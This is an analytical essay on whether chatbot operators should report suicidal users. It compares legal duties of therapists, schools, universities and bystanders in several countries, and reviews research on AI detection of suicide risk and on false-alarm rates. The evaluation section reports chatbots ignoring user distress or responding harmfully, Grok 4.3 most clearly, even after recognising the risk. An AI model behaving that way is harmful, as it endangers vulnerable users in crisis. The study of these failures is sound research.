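The best-known American case on a clinician's duty to act, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, arose after Prosenjit Poddar killed a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, in 1969. He had told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill her, and the psychologist had alerted the campus police. According to the California Supreme Court's summary of the parents' complaint, officers took Poddar into custody, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The hospital's head of psychiatry then ordered that nobody place him in a facility for evaluation. Tarasoff's parents sued, partly because nobody had warned them.

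A therapist reported the danger to the police, but the report failed to protect the victim. This is a good reason to distinguish reporting from protecting, though one case cannot show that such reports are useless. The court's first opinion, in 1974, described a duty to warn people whom a patient endangers. In 1976 the court broadened this to a duty to use "reasonable care to protect the intended victim". *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that a therapist could warn the victim, hospitalize the patient or notify the authorities, depending on the clinical facts.

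The duty covers danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal declined to extend it to a case where the patient was a danger only to herself. Tammy Bellah had died by suicide in 1973 while under the care of Daniel Greenson, a Berkeley psychiatrist who had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and written this in his notes. Her parents, who were living in New Jersey that academic year, argued that he should have warned them.

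The court accepted that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take preventive steps, and thought expert witnesses should help a trial court decide which steps were appropriate. But it refused to make the psychiatrist reveal the patient's confidences to her parents. It noted that under *Tarasoff* itself, therapists must keep a confidence "unless such disclosure is necessary to avert danger to others". It also thought a duty to disclose signs of suicidal tendencies could inhibit psychiatric treatment, though it did not test this prediction.

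The Bellahs lost anyway because they had sued too late. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court described the *Bellah* passage on a psychiatrist's duty of care as dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case. *Bellah* would be weak authority on its own, but the Supreme Court also endorsed its refusal to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide, so California's position is fairly secure.

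Griffin (2011, revised 2022), a lawyer for a Californian therapists' association, explains what this means in practice. A therapist might arrange for the client to go into hospital, consult the client's psychiatrist, schedule more frequent sessions or bring a relative into the treatment plan. No fixed list of steps suits every client. The therapist may call a relative or the police without consent if this is necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. She must make a reasonable effort to assess the risk, but the law does not require her to predict the client's behaviour correctly.

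Clinicians can still be negligent if they don't disclose a patient's suicide risk. Griffin cites *Gross v. Allen*, in which a court held a psychiatrist liable after he failed to tell a colleague about a patient's high suicide risk. The colleague was admitting her to an eating-disorder programme, where she died by suicide. Telling a clinician who is taking over a patient's care is a much smaller breach of confidence than telling the police.

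### Permission to tell someone

HIPAA, the federal privacy rule for American health care, also leaves the decision to the clinician. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the clause, 45 CFR 164.512(j). A clinician "may" disclose information if she believes in good faith that it is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat, and if the person she tells is reasonably able to help. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirms that the threat can be to the patient himself and that she can tell a relative or the police.

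HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* says its enforcement office will not second-guess a health professional who uses this exception in good faith. But the threat must still be imminent. Sophie Rottenberg wrote to ChatGPT in early November about a suicide plan for after Thanksgiving. A therapist who received the same message could have considered it very serious and still doubted whether the exception allowed a call to her parents that day.

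Texas has a similar rule for mental health professionals. The state's *Health and Safety Code* allows them to tell medical, mental health or police personnel if a patient will probably injure himself or someone else imminently. After the governor issued a public safety report in September 2019, the Texas Medical Board's *Governor's Texas Safety Action Report Directive on Providers’ Reporting to Law Enforcement* reminded doctors that the law "authorizes" such reports, but did not call them compulsory. HB 549, a bill in the Texas Legislature, stated that exceptions to confidentiality create no independent duty to disclose.

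### Two states where clinicians must report

New Jersey's law comes closest to what people mean when they call therapists mandated reporters. The state legislature's *An Act concerning health care professionals’ duty to warn and protect*, approved in 2018, covers doctors, psychologists, nurses, clinical social workers and family therapists. Their duty begins when a patient threatens imminent, serious violence against an identifiable person "or against himself", and a reasonable professional would believe the patient meant it. It can also begin without a spoken threat if the circumstances indicate the same danger.

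The clinician can meet this duty by arranging a voluntary admission or starting proceedings to commit the patient. If the patient is under 18, warning a parent is enough. Telling the police about the threat is another option.

But the 2018 act added a requirement that the clinician, whatever else she does, give the patient's name and other non-clinical identifying details to the local police chief, or to the State Police where a town has no full-time force. The police must then find out whether the patient has a firearms permit, which a court can revoke. The act does not require officers to visit the patient or check whether he is safe.

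Section 9.46 of New York's Mental Hygiene Law requires mental health professionals to report a patient who is likely to seriously harm themselves or others. The report goes to a county official, who passes it to the state's criminal justice agency if he or she agrees with it. Monroe County's *Reporting under NYS Mental Hygiene Law 9.46* explains that the requirement came from a 2013 gun law and does not replace normal clinical practice. Hamilton County warns clinicians that a report "will not help a mentally ill person receive emergency services", so in an emergency they must call 911 or follow their usual procedures.

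These reports may still save lives. Kalb and colleagues estimate that the risk of suicide is twice as high for people with access to a firearm, so removing a gun could matter more than a visit. But neither law is a good model for a chatbot company's report that is meant to bring help within the hour, because the patient's name goes to an official who checks a firearms record, and an ambulance comes only if someone calls for one separately.

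New Jersey clinicians must also treat the patient properly. In *Marshall v. Klebanov* (2006), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the case of Ellen Marshall, whom a psychiatrist had diagnosed with severe, recurrent depression. She came to her second appointment but did not see him, for reasons the two sides disputed, and died by suicide two days before the next one. The psychiatrist argued that state law protected him because he had faced no imminent threat, but the court held that the law does not protect a clinician who abandons a seriously depressed patient. A chatbot law that copied New Jersey's reporting clause would include only a small part of what a clinician there owes a patient.

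### What a pastor, a school and a university must know

Chatbot companies mostly deny providing therapy, so rulings about other kinds of helpers may offer a closer comparison than rulings about therapists, though an American court might not apply any of them to a chatbot operator. The rulings differ widely on how much a helper must know before a duty arises.

*Nally* concerned Kenneth Nally, who died by suicide in 1979 at age 24. Several weeks earlier, in hospital after a suicide attempt, he had separately told two pastors from his church that he was sorry he had survived. The pastors told nobody else. His parents sued the church, and an appeal court ruled that counsellors who are not therapists must refer suicidal people to professionals. The California Supreme Court overturned that ruling, holding that knowing about a danger, or being able to foresee it, does not by itself create a duty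 to prevent the harm.

The court also gave practical reasons. Unlike a hospital, the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. A duty might discourage people from offering free or religious counselling, and people in need might not seek help for fear that what they said could lead to an involuntary hold.

*Nally* is less helpful to a company that alone knew of a user's suicide plan. Nally's doctors knew that he was suicidal, and one had warned his parents. A psychiatrist offered to arrange an involuntary commitment, but his parents refused. The court could therefore call the link between the pastors' conduct and his death "tenuous at best", which would have been harder to write about someone who alone knew the danger. The court also stressed that it did not want to extend liability to voluntary, noncommercial help, which does not describe a company selling subscriptions.

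Three years later, in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), the Supreme Court of Maryland took a different view of school counsellors and children. Nicole Eisel, who was 13, died in an apparent pact with another girl. According to her father, she had told friends that she intended to kill herself, and some of them told a school counsellor. That counsellor and Nicole's own questioned her, but she denied having said it and they did not tell her parents.

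The court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are "on notice" of a child's or teenager's suicidal intent. It did not think Nicole's denial necessarily removed the danger, since teenagers are more likely to confide in friends than in a counsellor. It weighed a child's death against the trouble of informing a parent, and agreed with Nicole's father that a phone call would have been enough. The school could not rely on confidentiality, because its own policy for staff already ruled it out when a pupil might be suicidal.

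In *Eisel*, the court created a duty to take care that may include telling a parent, but did not mention a duty to tell the police. The two sides disagreed about whether the pupils had ever passed on the warning, and the court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the counsellors had been negligent. The jury found them not liable, according to *Student Suicide*, guidance from the American School Counselor Association.

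The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set a stricter test for university students, who are usually adults, in *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018). Han Nguyen, a 25-year-old doctoral student at MIT, died by suicide in 2009. Two years earlier he had told an assistant dean about two past attempts and frequent suicidal thoughts, but said he had no specific plan and was not imminently suicidal. He let the dean contact his psychiatrist, then withdrew permission. While in Massachusetts, he saw at least nine private mental health professionals over more than ninety visits.

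Goodwin's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Describes Legal Duty For University Suicide Prevention Efforts* (2018), by the law firm that defended MIT, sets out the test. A university has a duty only if it actually knows that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated a plan or intention to die by suicide. Suicidal thoughts alone do not trigger the duty, and non-clinical staff need not probe for unstated intentions. MIT knew of no such plan or recent attempt, so it owed Nguyen no duty. *Negligence on the Part of a University or College* (2019), a summary in a psychiatry and law journal, adds that the court considered Nguyen's rights to privacy and self-determination in judging the dean's conduct.

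Under the ruling, a university that has this duty must act reasonably, which means following its suicide prevention protocol if it has one. Otherwise, it should contact officials who can help the student get clinical care, and notify the student's emergency contact if the student refuses care. In an emergency, it should contact the police, fire service or medical responders. A chatbot company might follow a similar order by first offering a counsellor, then alerting a contact the user has chosen, and calling emergency services only as a last resort.

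In *Bonafini vs. G6 Hospitality Property, LLC* (2022), the Massachusetts Appeals Court rejected a claim by a guest's estate that motel staff should have called the police for a welfare check. In March 2015, Michael Bonafini's mother told staff on two consecutive days that he was at risk of suicide, and his wife came to the motel on the third day. Staff phoned his room twice but would not give out its number, and he died there. The court reasoned that even if a motel could have such a duty, it did not arise here because the family had not told staff about a recent attempt or a stated plan.

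The warnings in *Eisel* and *Bonafini* both came from other people, so their content mattered more than their source. Nicole's friends allegedly repeated her stated intention to kill herself, while Bonafini's family conveyed a fear. Nicole's age also mattered, because the Maryland court relied on a parent's power to protect a child. Under the Massachusetts test, a message like Rottenberg's, with a plan and a rough date, would count as a stated plan, but a user's wish to be dead would not.

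### Crisis lines and their own rules

*Nally* makes it hard to argue that volunteers on a California helpline must report suicidal callers. The lower court in that case favored a broad duty to refer people to professionals, but even it exempted services such as teen hotlines.

American crisis lines that send rescuers without a caller's consent do so largely under their own policies or their network's rules. Trans Lifeline generally refuses to call the authorities without consent, which shows that an American hotline can choose otherwise. Samaritans and CALM set different limits in Britain.

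Callers can therefore choose a line whose policy suits them, if the line explains that policy before they start talking. A reporting law for all chatbots would remove much of that choice.

### Rules in other countries

Under the General Medical Council's guidance on confidentiality, British doctors should usually accept an adult patient's refusal to have their information shared, even if it leaves the patient at risk of death or serious harm. This does not apply if the refusal puts somebody else at risk or the patient lacks the capacity to make that decision.

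This protects confidentiality more strongly than American law does, but less than it first appears to. Severe distress can impair capacity, and official British advice on sharing information to prevent suicide says that someone at imminent risk may well lack it. In England and Wales, if a person's mental disorder and the risk are serious enough, clinicians can also detain them under the Mental Health Act without showing that they lack capacity. A doctor who requests an assessment for detention has to tell other professionals about the patient.

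The national privacy laws of Canada and Australia mainly permit disclosure rather than require it. Canada's law for private companies lets an organisation disclose information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The organisation must then inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. Australia's Privacy Act allows disclosure to lessen or prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety when getting consent would be unreasonable or impracticable. This exception does not use the word "imminent", so it could cover a plan that is weeks away.

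France and Germany go further in one respect, because their duties to help apply to everyone. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code makes it a crime to deliberately fail to help someone in danger when helping would pose no risk to oneself or others. People can meet this duty by helping in person or calling for help. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. French courts look for a danger that needs immediate action, so the duty does not cover every worrying remark.

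Germany's equivalent, section 323c of its Criminal Code, carries up to a year in prison or a fine, and requires only help that is necessary and reasonable to expect. A person's free decision to die can limit this duty. In 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittals of two doctors who had not tried to save patients who had freely decided to die. Judging whether such a decision was free is hard even for a doctor who knows the patient, and much harder for a company that has only read messages.

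### Where attempted suicide is a crime

In countries where attempted suicide is a crime, a duty to tell the police about a suicidal person may lead officers to treat that person as a suspect instead of someone who needs help. The World Health Organization counted at least 23 such countries in 2023. Guyana and Pakistan repealed their offences in 2022, and Ghana and Malaysia did so in 2023. Kenya's High Court ruled that country's offence unconstitutional in January 2025.

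In countries where attempted suicide is a crime, someone who has only told a chatbot about a plan may have committed no offence, because a statement of intent is not usually an attempt. But if officers arrive after an attempt has begun, the report that brought them may also help to prosecute the survivor. A company that applied one reporting rule worldwide would expose users in those countries to this risk, so the rule would need at least an exception for them.

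India's Mental Healthcare Act of 2017 requires the government to provide care, treatment and rehabilitation to people who have attempted suicide, to reduce the risk of another attempt. That duty falls on the government, so the act does not require everyone who hears a statement of suicidal intent to report it. The act also presumes that anyone who attempts suicide is under severe stress, and protects them from trial and punishment unless someone proves otherwise. In 2024 a new criminal code dropped the general offence of attempted suicide, but kept one for attempts intended to force or stop a public servant's official action.

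### One statement in three places

Suppose an adult tells a therapist in California, a GP in England and a stranger on a train in France that he has decided to kill himself in four days and does not want anyone else to know.

The Californian therapist has to respond. She should ask about the plan, his past attempts and what might keep him safe until Saturday. If he agrees to see a psychiatrist that afternoon and to let his brother stay with him, she might meet her duty without calling anyone against his will. If he refuses everything and leaves, she may call his brother or the police, provided she believes the threat is serious and imminent. No Californian rule automatically requires her to call, but if he died, experts could argue in court that any competent therapist would have done so.

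The GP in England should also assess the danger and offer urgent help, but the patient's capacity to make the decision matters more there. If he has capacity, the GP should usually respect his wish that his family not be told. She can still ask for an assessment under the Mental Health Act if she thinks he may need to be detained. If he lacks capacity, she may share information as needed in his interests.

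The French stranger probably commits no crime by doing nothing on Tuesday, because the danger is four days away. If the man says he will kill himself when the train stops, the stranger must do what he safely can, which may mean staying with the man or calling the emergency services. The more immediate danger would also make the therapist's and the GP's duties more urgent, and make it easier for either of them to justify calling the emergency services.

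All three listeners can at least see and hear the man. The table compares when the main duties begin and whether they include telling an authority about an adult. The Maryland row concerns children instead.

| Helper | What brings the rule into play | What the helper must do | Must the helper tell an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist in California | Knowledge that the client is likely to attempt suicide | Take reasonable preventive steps | No fixed duty, but the therapist may do so |
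| Mental health professional in Texas | Probable imminent injury to the patient | The disclosure rule leaves this to the professional | No, but the professional may do so |
| Clinician in New Jersey | A credible, imminent threat of serious self-harm | Take at least one listed protective step and notify police | Yes, for a firearms check |
| Mental health professional in New York | A judgement that the patient is likely to cause serious harm to himself | Report to a county official, alongside normal care | Yes, but the report does not bring emergency help |
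| Pastor or other non-therapist counsellor in California | Knowledge of the danger is not enough | No general duty to prevent suicide | No |
| School counsellor in Maryland | Notice of a pupil's suicidal intent | Use reasonable means, which may include warning a parent | No fixed duty |
| University in Massachusetts | Actual knowledge of a recent attempt or a stated plan or intention | Follow a protocol, or seek care and then notify an emergency contact | In an emergency, it should contact responders |
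| GP in England | Concern about a patient's safety | Assess the patient and offer care, usually respecting a capable adult's refusal | No general duty |
| Anyone in France | Immediate danger, if help is possible without risk | Help in person or call for help | Only if calling for help is the way to assist |

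## Can a chatbot tell who is in danger?

A chatbot company with a duty to act on imminent risk would first have to recognise the risk. Current AI models recognise most outright statements of suicidal intent, but they do much worse when the signs are indirect or emerge gradually. Nobody has shown that they can predict which users will attempt suicide, and clinicians can't do so reliably either.

### What clinicians can predict

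*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years on predicting suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths over time. Risk factors such as a psychiatric diagnosis or an earlier attempt predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance, and predictions had not improved over those 50 years.

The meta-analysis did not test the overall impressions that therapists form of their patients. *Suicide risk assessment*, a paper on how unpredictable suicidal behaviour is, objects that no therapist would judge a patient by one or two isolated factors. The objection is fair, but the evidence on overall impressions isn't encouraging. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health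 services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Some of those judgements may have been right when they were made, since a person's risk can rise later.

Knowing that a patient has suicidal thoughts helps predict suicide less than most people would expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes several meta-analyses that found only a weak link between such thoughts and later suicide. Among patients with mood disorders, those with suicidal thoughts had about 1.5 times the odds of dying by suicide as those without, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference. The link is probably weak partly because many patients have suicidal thoughts and never act on them.

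Most of this research covers long periods. The average study in Franklin and colleagues' analysis lasted nearly ten years, while a chatbot company would want to know whether a user is in danger tonight. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that people often move from thinking about suicide to attempting it within days or hours, even if the first thoughts came years before. The long studies are therefore little help in judging the risk to someone who has just written that they will kill themselves this evening, which any clinician would treat as an emergency. They are more useful for the much larger number of users who mention suicidal thoughts but no plan.

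Franklin and colleagues hoped that machine learning would do better by combining many weak signals. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, using 53 studies with 35 million records in total. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the algorithms correctly flagged 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of everyone else. Of the people they flagged, 6% to 17% went on to harm themselves or die by suicide (the positive predictive value). Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than the old questionnaires, and too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who gets treatment.

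They also showed that the positive predictive value depends heavily on whom an algorithm screens. Suppose a flag multiplies a person's odds of harm by ten, slightly better than the algorithms managed. Among patients who have just left hospital after harming themselves, about 16% do so again within a year, so 66% of flags for repeat self-harm would be right. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so only 0.1% of flags for suicide would be right.

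ChatGPT's users as a whole are much closer in suicide risk to the general population than to hospital patients, but users who have typed out a plan may be closer to the patients. This is a good reason for any reporting rule to start from what users state outright. Software that inferred danger from mood or sleeping hours would be screening a far larger group, very few of whom are about to attempt suicide.

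### Sorting explicit statements by severity

Krishnan and colleagues, whose study of forum posts supplied the four-level scale of "Indicator", "Ideation", "Behavior" and "Attempt", also tested how well AI could apply it. They first tried OpenAI's moderation tool, a standard filter that developers use to flag harmful text. It was good at separating the two severe levels from the two mild ones, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But it put 69 of the 123 "Behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "Ideation" posts in "Attempt", the level that calls for emergency care. The researchers set the cut-off scores between levels by hand, so better cut-offs might have reduced these errors.

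General-purpose AI models were better at sorting posts into the finer levels when the researchers gave them a psychiatrist's written definition of each level. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model, chose the same level as the psychiatrist for 59% of posts and came within one level for 89%. Larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 matched him on about 52%. Every method did worst on "Ideation", where a post can express hopelessness without making clear whether the writer is suicidal.

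The psychiatrist whose ratings served as the reference also wrote the models' instructions, which gives the models an advantage over the moderation tool. He based each rating on a single post, and nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the main test doesn't show how often these systems would flag ordinary conversation. A second test provides some evidence, using 405 short statements written by clinicians, some with no self-harm content. The moderation tool's score for separating severe from mild statements fell to about 0.4 because it rated milder ones too highly. A company that reported everyone in the tool's top category would send emergency help to many people who needed an appointment instead.

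Other researchers have also found that chatbots struggle to tell intermediate levels of risk apart. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies published between 2021 and 2025. In the largest, experts sorted 30 questions by risk, and researchers put each question to three chatbots 100 times. All three declined to answer the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, but the chatbots did not treat the levels in between (low, medium and high risk) differently. In a study of cases involving American veterans, chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the exact results are out of date, but the difficulty with intermediate risk seems to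 have lasted, since Krishnan and colleagues found it in models from 2026.

A reporting rule based on imminent risk has to separate someone with a vague plan from someone who has set a date, or someone who has set a date next month from someone who intends to act tonight. These decisions are harder than recognizing that a goodbye message is urgent.

### Signs that come out gradually

Many people never explicitly state suicidal intent. Peart and colleagues tested what happens when someone shows signs of distress while asking for help with other things. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and working out what to cook. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, for example, the user mentioned sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding people.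 The signs either all appeared in the last message or were spread out, with one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case, and they expected almost the same response whether the signs were grouped or spread out.

Responses varied between models. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations and counted how often the final reply met the support workers' standard.

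| Model | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 26% | 4% |

A model could notice something and still give a reply that fell short of the standard. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out signs, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. Grok 4.3 ignored the distress completely in 57% of these conversations. None of the signs amounted to a suicide plan, so the study tests whether models notice distress and provides little evidence about imminent risk. The study also tested the models without the extra safety software that companies add to their public chatbots, such as OpenAI's safety summaries.

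Peart and colleagues cite other work that deals directly with suicide. DeepSeek-R1, an older model, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. When another team gave three assistants the same messages from a suicidal user, the assistants intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time if the messages came in a single prompt and 50% of the time if they came over five turns. The single prompt also included an instruction to consider everything the user had said, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Hanson describes a user who mentioned wondering about death lately to a chatbot, which treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

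Newer models can be better at recognizing when a user is in danger. When a simulated user hinted at suicide in ways that required cultural knowledge to understand, GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

A reporting rule triggered by explicit statements would miss people who only hint at suicidal intent, and some groups hint more than others. Peart and colleagues note that men tend to seek help for their mental health less often than women, and that people in some communities describe distress through physical complaints. Extending the rule to indirect signs would cover more of these people, but also a large number of students who are sleeping badly and skipping lectures for other reasons.

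### Noticing a crisis and still handling it badly

A chatbot can recognise that a user is in crisis and still give an unsafe reply. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbot set-ups for a Singaporean government agency. An AI model played six invented people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. After 960 conversations of 20 turns each, a second AI model judged whether the chatbot had recognised the danger and whether its replies were harmful.

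GPT-5.5 fully recognised the risk in 98% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 100% of those about a plan. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 both did so in 100% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 77% and 70%, respectively, of those about a plan. Three Character.AI characters scored between 62% and 88% on suicidal thoughts but only 17% to 28% on plans, whereas a system meant to catch imminent risk should do better on plans.

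The scoring may exaggerate these drops. If the chatbot missed even one message about planning, the conversation could not count as fully recognised, and this rule mainly affects the planning conversations. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave the highest planning score to another OpenAI model. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour its own maker's models.

Grok 4.3 is the clearest example of a chatbot that recognises risk but still responds harmfully. It recognised the risk in 85% of all its conversations, yet the judge counted at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 82.5% of them. An operator could therefore have enough information to send an alert while its chatbot is making things worse. A chatbot could also respond safely without recognising the risk, so a law requiring alerts would not by itself make the conversation safer.

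*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called VERA-MH to test whether an AI model can grade the safety of chatbots' behaviour as consistently as clinicians do. Clinicians and an AI judge graded 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. So an AI model can grade another chatbot's behaviour about as consistently as a clinician can. People sometimes cite VERA-MH as evidence that AI can also judge suicide risk as well as clinicians can, but the study did not test whether anyone could predict a suicide attempt, and could not have, because the users were simulated.

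The AI judge rated half of the 90 conversations as potentially harmful because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment. A human reviewer deciding whether to report one of these users would lack the most important information. Real conversations may be even harder to assess. The researchers designed some simulated users to be guarded and others to be open, but the clinicians' impressions of their openness matched the design only 36.5% of the time.

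### Jokes, homework, fiction and missing addresses

People who aren't in danger can use the same words as people who are. When Facebook (2018) explained how it detected suicidal posts, its example of a misleading phrase was someone saying they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. A keyword search can't distinguish that from a real threat of suicide.

Schools that monitor pupils' accounts have had many false alarms. Reason (2024), summarising a New York Times article about a Missouri school, reports that an administrator arrived at work to 26 alerts about students who were researching suicide for a class. Software there also flagged *The Importance of Being Earnest*. Police woke a 16-year-old girl's family in the middle of the night because of a poem she had written. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, describes a student in Kansas who set off an alert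 by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

Modern language models take context into account far better than keyword filters and would probably not flag Oscar Wilde, but fiction is harder for them. A novelist drafting a character's suicide note can send a chatbot the same text as a user who hides his own plans by claiming to be writing a novel. A company could avoid reporting novelists by exempting everything labelled as fiction, but users could then easily get around its safeguards.

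Facebook resolved some of the ambiguity by looking at how friends responded to posts. When the danger was immediate, friends often wrote comments like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments like "Call anytime". A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't include replies from friends.

A chatbot can ask users whether they are in danger. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes Alongside, a school chatbot that tells the student it is worried and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, it asks what is happening, goes through a standard set of questions about severity, directs the student to a crisis line and notifies the school. If the student says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours. Asking would identify most jokes and homework in seconds. It works less well for someone who is in danger and denies it,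 because 24 hours may be too long to wait.

An ambulance crew also needs an address. Facebook used AI to piece together a user's location from the information it held, according to WHYY's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. A chatbot company may have only a rough location from the user's internet connection or a years-old billing address.

### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

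A worked example shows how these errors would add up for a very large chatbot. All the numbers are assumptions, chosen to favor the software. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and 80,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are in imminent danger in a given week. The software flags 90% of those people and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged case and keep 80% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

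| Stage | People in danger | People not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 80,000 | 799,920,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by software | 72,000 | 799,920 | 8% |
| Kept after human review | 57,600 | about 40,000 | 59% |

The software correctly classifies 99.9% of the people who are safe, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are still false alarms because far more people are safe than in danger. Human reviewers remove most of the false alarms, but they also read and dismiss the cases of 14,400 people who are in danger. The software overlooks another 8,000, so the system misses 22,400 in all.

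If each review takes ten minutes, the company needs about 865 reviewers working at all times. With 40-hour weeks, that means roughly 3,600 full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays or sick leave.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Change | Share of final alerts that are right | People in danger missed | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 22,400 | 865 |
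| Software catches 50% of people in danger | 44% | 48,000 | 833 |
| Software wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 13% | 22,400 | 8,007 |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest | 94% | 22,400 | 151 |
| Only 8,000 users are in danger | 13% | 2,240 | 801 |
| Reviewers keep 20% of false alerts | 26% | 22,400 | 865 |

The rate of wrong flags has the largest effect. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% makes most of the final alerts false and multiplies the number of reviewers needed by nine. The share of users in danger affects accuracy just as much, but a company can't choose it. The number of people missed depends on how many of those in danger the software and the reviewers catch.

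None of the 2026 tests measured the rate of wrong flags on a large sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, so nobody outside the companies can say whether 0.1% is realistic. That rate is far lower than the 5% to 9% in Spittal and colleagues' review. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is in danger by 900, compared with about ten for the algorithms in the review. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the algorithms mostly worked from medical records and many of them were set to flag about one person in twenty. An explicit statement of intent is much stronger evidence than a medical history, but it would have to be about 90 times as strong for a reporting system to reach the accuracy in the example.

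The figure of 80,000 also depends on what "in danger" means. If it meant only people who would otherwise die, and Sam Altman's guess of 1,500 deaths a week were right, the reviewers would forward alerts about roughly 1,080 of those people and 40,000 others, so fewer than 3% of the final alerts would concern someone who would have died. This definition is too strict, because preventing an attempt is worthwhile even if the person would have survived it.

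Whether 59% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Many people flagged by mistake would still be distressed and might welcome an offer to talk to a counsellor. Even the software's 8% is acceptable for showing a helpline number, which would only briefly annoy a user who doesn't need it. If police responded to every final alert, they would visit about 40,000 people a week who were in no imminent danger.

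### Facebook's alerts to emergency services

Facebook built a system much like this before chatbots became popular. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced that the company was using software to find suicidal posts and live videos, and that first responders had made more than 100 wellness checks in the previous month as a result. Trained staff reviewed each case before anyone contacted the authorities. A year later, the company's head of safety told NPR that there had been 3,500 reports in twelve months. Facebook did not use the system in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

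Ten a day is far fewer than the example above, which produces about 14,000, so Facebook evidently reserved calls to the authorities for a small number of cases. An operator can always keep its reports rare by setting a high threshold, but outsiders can't tell how many people in danger it then misses.

Facebook never said how many of the 3,500 were real emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2019), Mark Zuckerberg described them as people "who needed help", which assumes that every alert was right. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, told NPR that a system able to send police to someone's home needed more openness. Facebook's safety head replied that publishing details might let people game the system. That concern applies to the detection rules, but hardly to the share of false alarms.

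The way Facebook trained its software adds to the doubt. Facebook used posts that friends and family had reported, along with its own reviewers' decisions. The software therefore learned to match the reviewers' decisions, and if they tended to overlook a certain kind of person, it would have learned to overlook them too.

The New York Times obtained four police reports about Facebook's alerts in 2018. In one case, the newspaper reported, an officer visited a woman who denied having suicidal thoughts. He believed she might harm herself anyway, told her she had to go to hospital either voluntarily or in police custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. The account doesn't show whether he was right, but it does show that a responder may give an alert more weight than the person's own denial, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily end when the person says it is false.

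### Monitoring in schools

Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly sell schools software that monitors what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) says such software covers millions of students in the United States. In a survey cited by *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, nine in ten secondary school teachers said their school monitored students online.

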